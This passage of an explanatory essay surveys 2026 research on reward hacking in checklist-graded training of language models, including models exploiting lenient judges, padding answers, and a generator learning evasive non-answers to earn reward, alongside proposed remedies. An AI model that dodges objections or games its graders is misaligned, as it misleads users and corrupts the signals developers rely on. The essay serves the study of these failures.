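A developer may be able to predict which shortcut a model will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply how often the untrained model produces a faulty pattern by how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 of their main training runs where a model exploited the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest product. Suppose an assistant dodges 9% of objections before training and the judge accepts a fifth of the dodges. The product is 1.8%, compared with 0.1% for a pattern that the judge always accepts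 but that appears in only one reply in a thousand. However, the patterns in the study, such as an answer consisting of a single bracket, were much cruder than a dodge.

Even a perfect judge would not help if the checklist left out the point that mattered. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three leading models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they marked with the checklist, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had become about one point more complete but one point less relevant and nearly three points less concise.

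Mahmoud and colleagues think the make-up of the lists may explain this. Items that reward a reply for including something carried 90% of the weight, and items that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 9%. A model trained on such a list gains by adding material and loses little by straying off topic. The evidence is only correlational, and the panel may have its own biases, such as a preference for short answers. The imbalance need not help a reply that dodges the objection, since an item requiring the café would easily catch a reply that leaves it out, but someone has to write that item. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, argues that existing lists often miss the task-specific points that matter most, and has a model research the question before it writes the items.

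### Making checklists harder to game

Some of the strongest results of 2026 come from changing the checklist during training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts with one item and adds another every 100 steps, giving the newest item half the total weight. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of replies on each item, so the method needs no stronger judge. In 70.5% of comparisons, people preferred the trained model's short fiction to the original model's. The trained model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while training on a fixed checklist levelled off within a few hundred.

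The method also improved the HealthBench score by 14.6%, more than lists written for each question did. This seems to conflict with the poor results that Gunjal and colleagues got from generic items, but they applied all of theirs at once and had the judge score each reply separately. How a developer uses the items can evidently matter as much as how specific they are. Still, a judge can't learn from a general item that the café is the point at issue, no matter when the item is used. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simpler way to vary the target, by leaving out a random selection of items at each step. That could backfire here, because the judge wouldn't penalize a dodge when the crucial item was missing.

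Another remedy is to penalise material that the reply didn't need. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a grader divides each reply into small units and calculates its *precision*, the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines precision P with the checklist score R in a weighted harmonic mean, which with equal weights is

2PR / (P + R)

The dodge would score only 0.18 if one in ten of its units were relevant to the objection, even on the careless checklist, where its R is 1.0. The concession, with an R of 0.7 and no unnecessary units, would score 0.82. This works only if the grader judges what is necessary against the objection. A grader that treated the manager as asking for a Sunday plan would count every line of the rota as necessary.

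Developers can also write checklist items after seeing what goes wrong. *RARE* (2026) reports that, on video tasks, items penalising flaws seen in the model's own output worked better than items rewarding desired qualities, and beat fixed lists by 3.8 points on average. When Gunjal and colleagues had a model guess likely mistakes in advance, the resulting items made no difference. In the library example, a useful item might penalise an answer that "continues to plan Sunday opening as if the café had not come up". A developer would probably think of that item only after reading some answers that dodge the objection.

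### When good answers miss what the user needs

An answer that dodges an objection is hard to catch partly because it is well written. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 pairs of answers that were both good in general but differed in whether they met one user's needs. Each pair responded to a real question that came with a list of points the user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover those points and the other to avoid them.

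Human annotators gave both the chosen and the rejected answers average scores of at least 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the rejected answers scored 0.3 to 0.7 lower. On the user's own points, the chosen answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

Gemini 3 Flash was also the best judge, choosing the right answer in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. Reward models that return a single score ranged from 49% to 75%. When the researchers gave Gemini the user's list of points, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. This is partly because the same lists had guided the writing of the answers, but the result does show that Gemini could recognise the better answer when given the list.

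In most of the tests, the judge saw nothing about the user, so some of the errors were unavoidable. But in one published example, the question alone should have been enough to choose correctly. A student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The preferred answer recommends an open conversation with the supervisor. The rejected one gives sensible advice on making the research more interesting but never says whether to tell the supervisor. It closely resembles the library reply, and a judge with the checklist item "says whether to tell the supervisor" could reject it without knowing anything else about the student.

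### A penalty for avoiding the question

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, found that a model learned to avoid questions when its reward checked for the wrong things. They were training a detector to find false claims in AI answers. To give it hard examples, they trained a second model, the generator, to write false answers that the detector would often miss.

The detector examined each reply ten times. If the detector caught the reply at least once, the generator's reward was 1 minus the share of times the reply was caught. To stop the generator from writing true answers, the researchers gave this reward only if the reply lacked the correct answer or named something found in neither the question nor the source documents.

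An evasive answer satisfies this rule without saying anything false. One of the researchers' examples is a question about the year of death of the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy. An answer that names William Crookes and calls him a prominent chemist of the mid-19th century omits the year, so it passes the check that the answer is missing. It is also true, so the detector should seldom flag it. If the detector flagged it once in ten tries, the generator would earn 0.9, compared with 0.3 for a false year flagged seven times in ten.

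Yang and colleagues therefore gave a reward of −1 to evasive, trivial or refusing answers. To identify the evasive ones, they prompted a model to consider whether the answer supplied the requested information, regardless of whether the information was right.

Without the penalty, 277 of 500 test answers earned a positive reward, compared with 91 when it was applied. We would expect this if many of the 277 were evasive, but the researchers checked only ten answers from each version by hand. Of these, nine were really false with the penalty and seven without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

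An assistant could face the same incentive if its reward penalised false statements but didn't check whether it had answered the question. Its safest policy would then be to say something true about another subject. But the generator's penalty would need changing before anyone used it on an assistant, because it doesn't distinguish an open refusal from a dodge. EvasionBench's "fully evasive" label doesn't either.

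### When a direct answer is not what the user needs

A checklist that accepts only a direct answer fails when the question assumes something false. If visits next door never rose, the assistant could satisfy an item such as "states why visits rose next door" only by inventing a cause, so the item should also accept an answer that corrects the assumption.

An automatically written checklist can handle one mistake in a question well and another badly, as an example in *Rubrics as Rewards* shows. The question is about how K_sp values affect the solubility of boric acid, although these values describe ionic compounds and boric acid isn't one. The checklist leaves room for the correction, since it calls for a discussion of the values "even though boric acid is a covalent compound". But the question also mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and the checklist repeats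 the word and gives points for explaining what they do. A reply that asked what the user meant would lose those points.

A person who raises an objection may want comfort more than an argument. Suppose the manager adds that the library may close and that nothing they try seems to work. A reply that went straight to the evidence about the café would be responsive but tactless. The checklist for that message could require the assistant to respond to the worry first and allow it to put off discussing the café.

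That exception creates a loophole, since a model could learn to treat every objection as a request for sympathy. The library reply, with its warm thanks, already does this to some extent. Setting the checklist before the assistant replies would help, because the assistant then couldn't choose a standard to suit its answer. But the item writer might still misjudge what the user wanted, so when the message is unclear, the checklist should include credit for asking the user to clarify.

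The item "does not treat the objection as settled if it still stands" could also apply in either case. A comforting reply can meet it by saying that the café question is fair and can wait until tomorrow, but the rota can't, because it schedules Sunday opening as though the manager had agreed.
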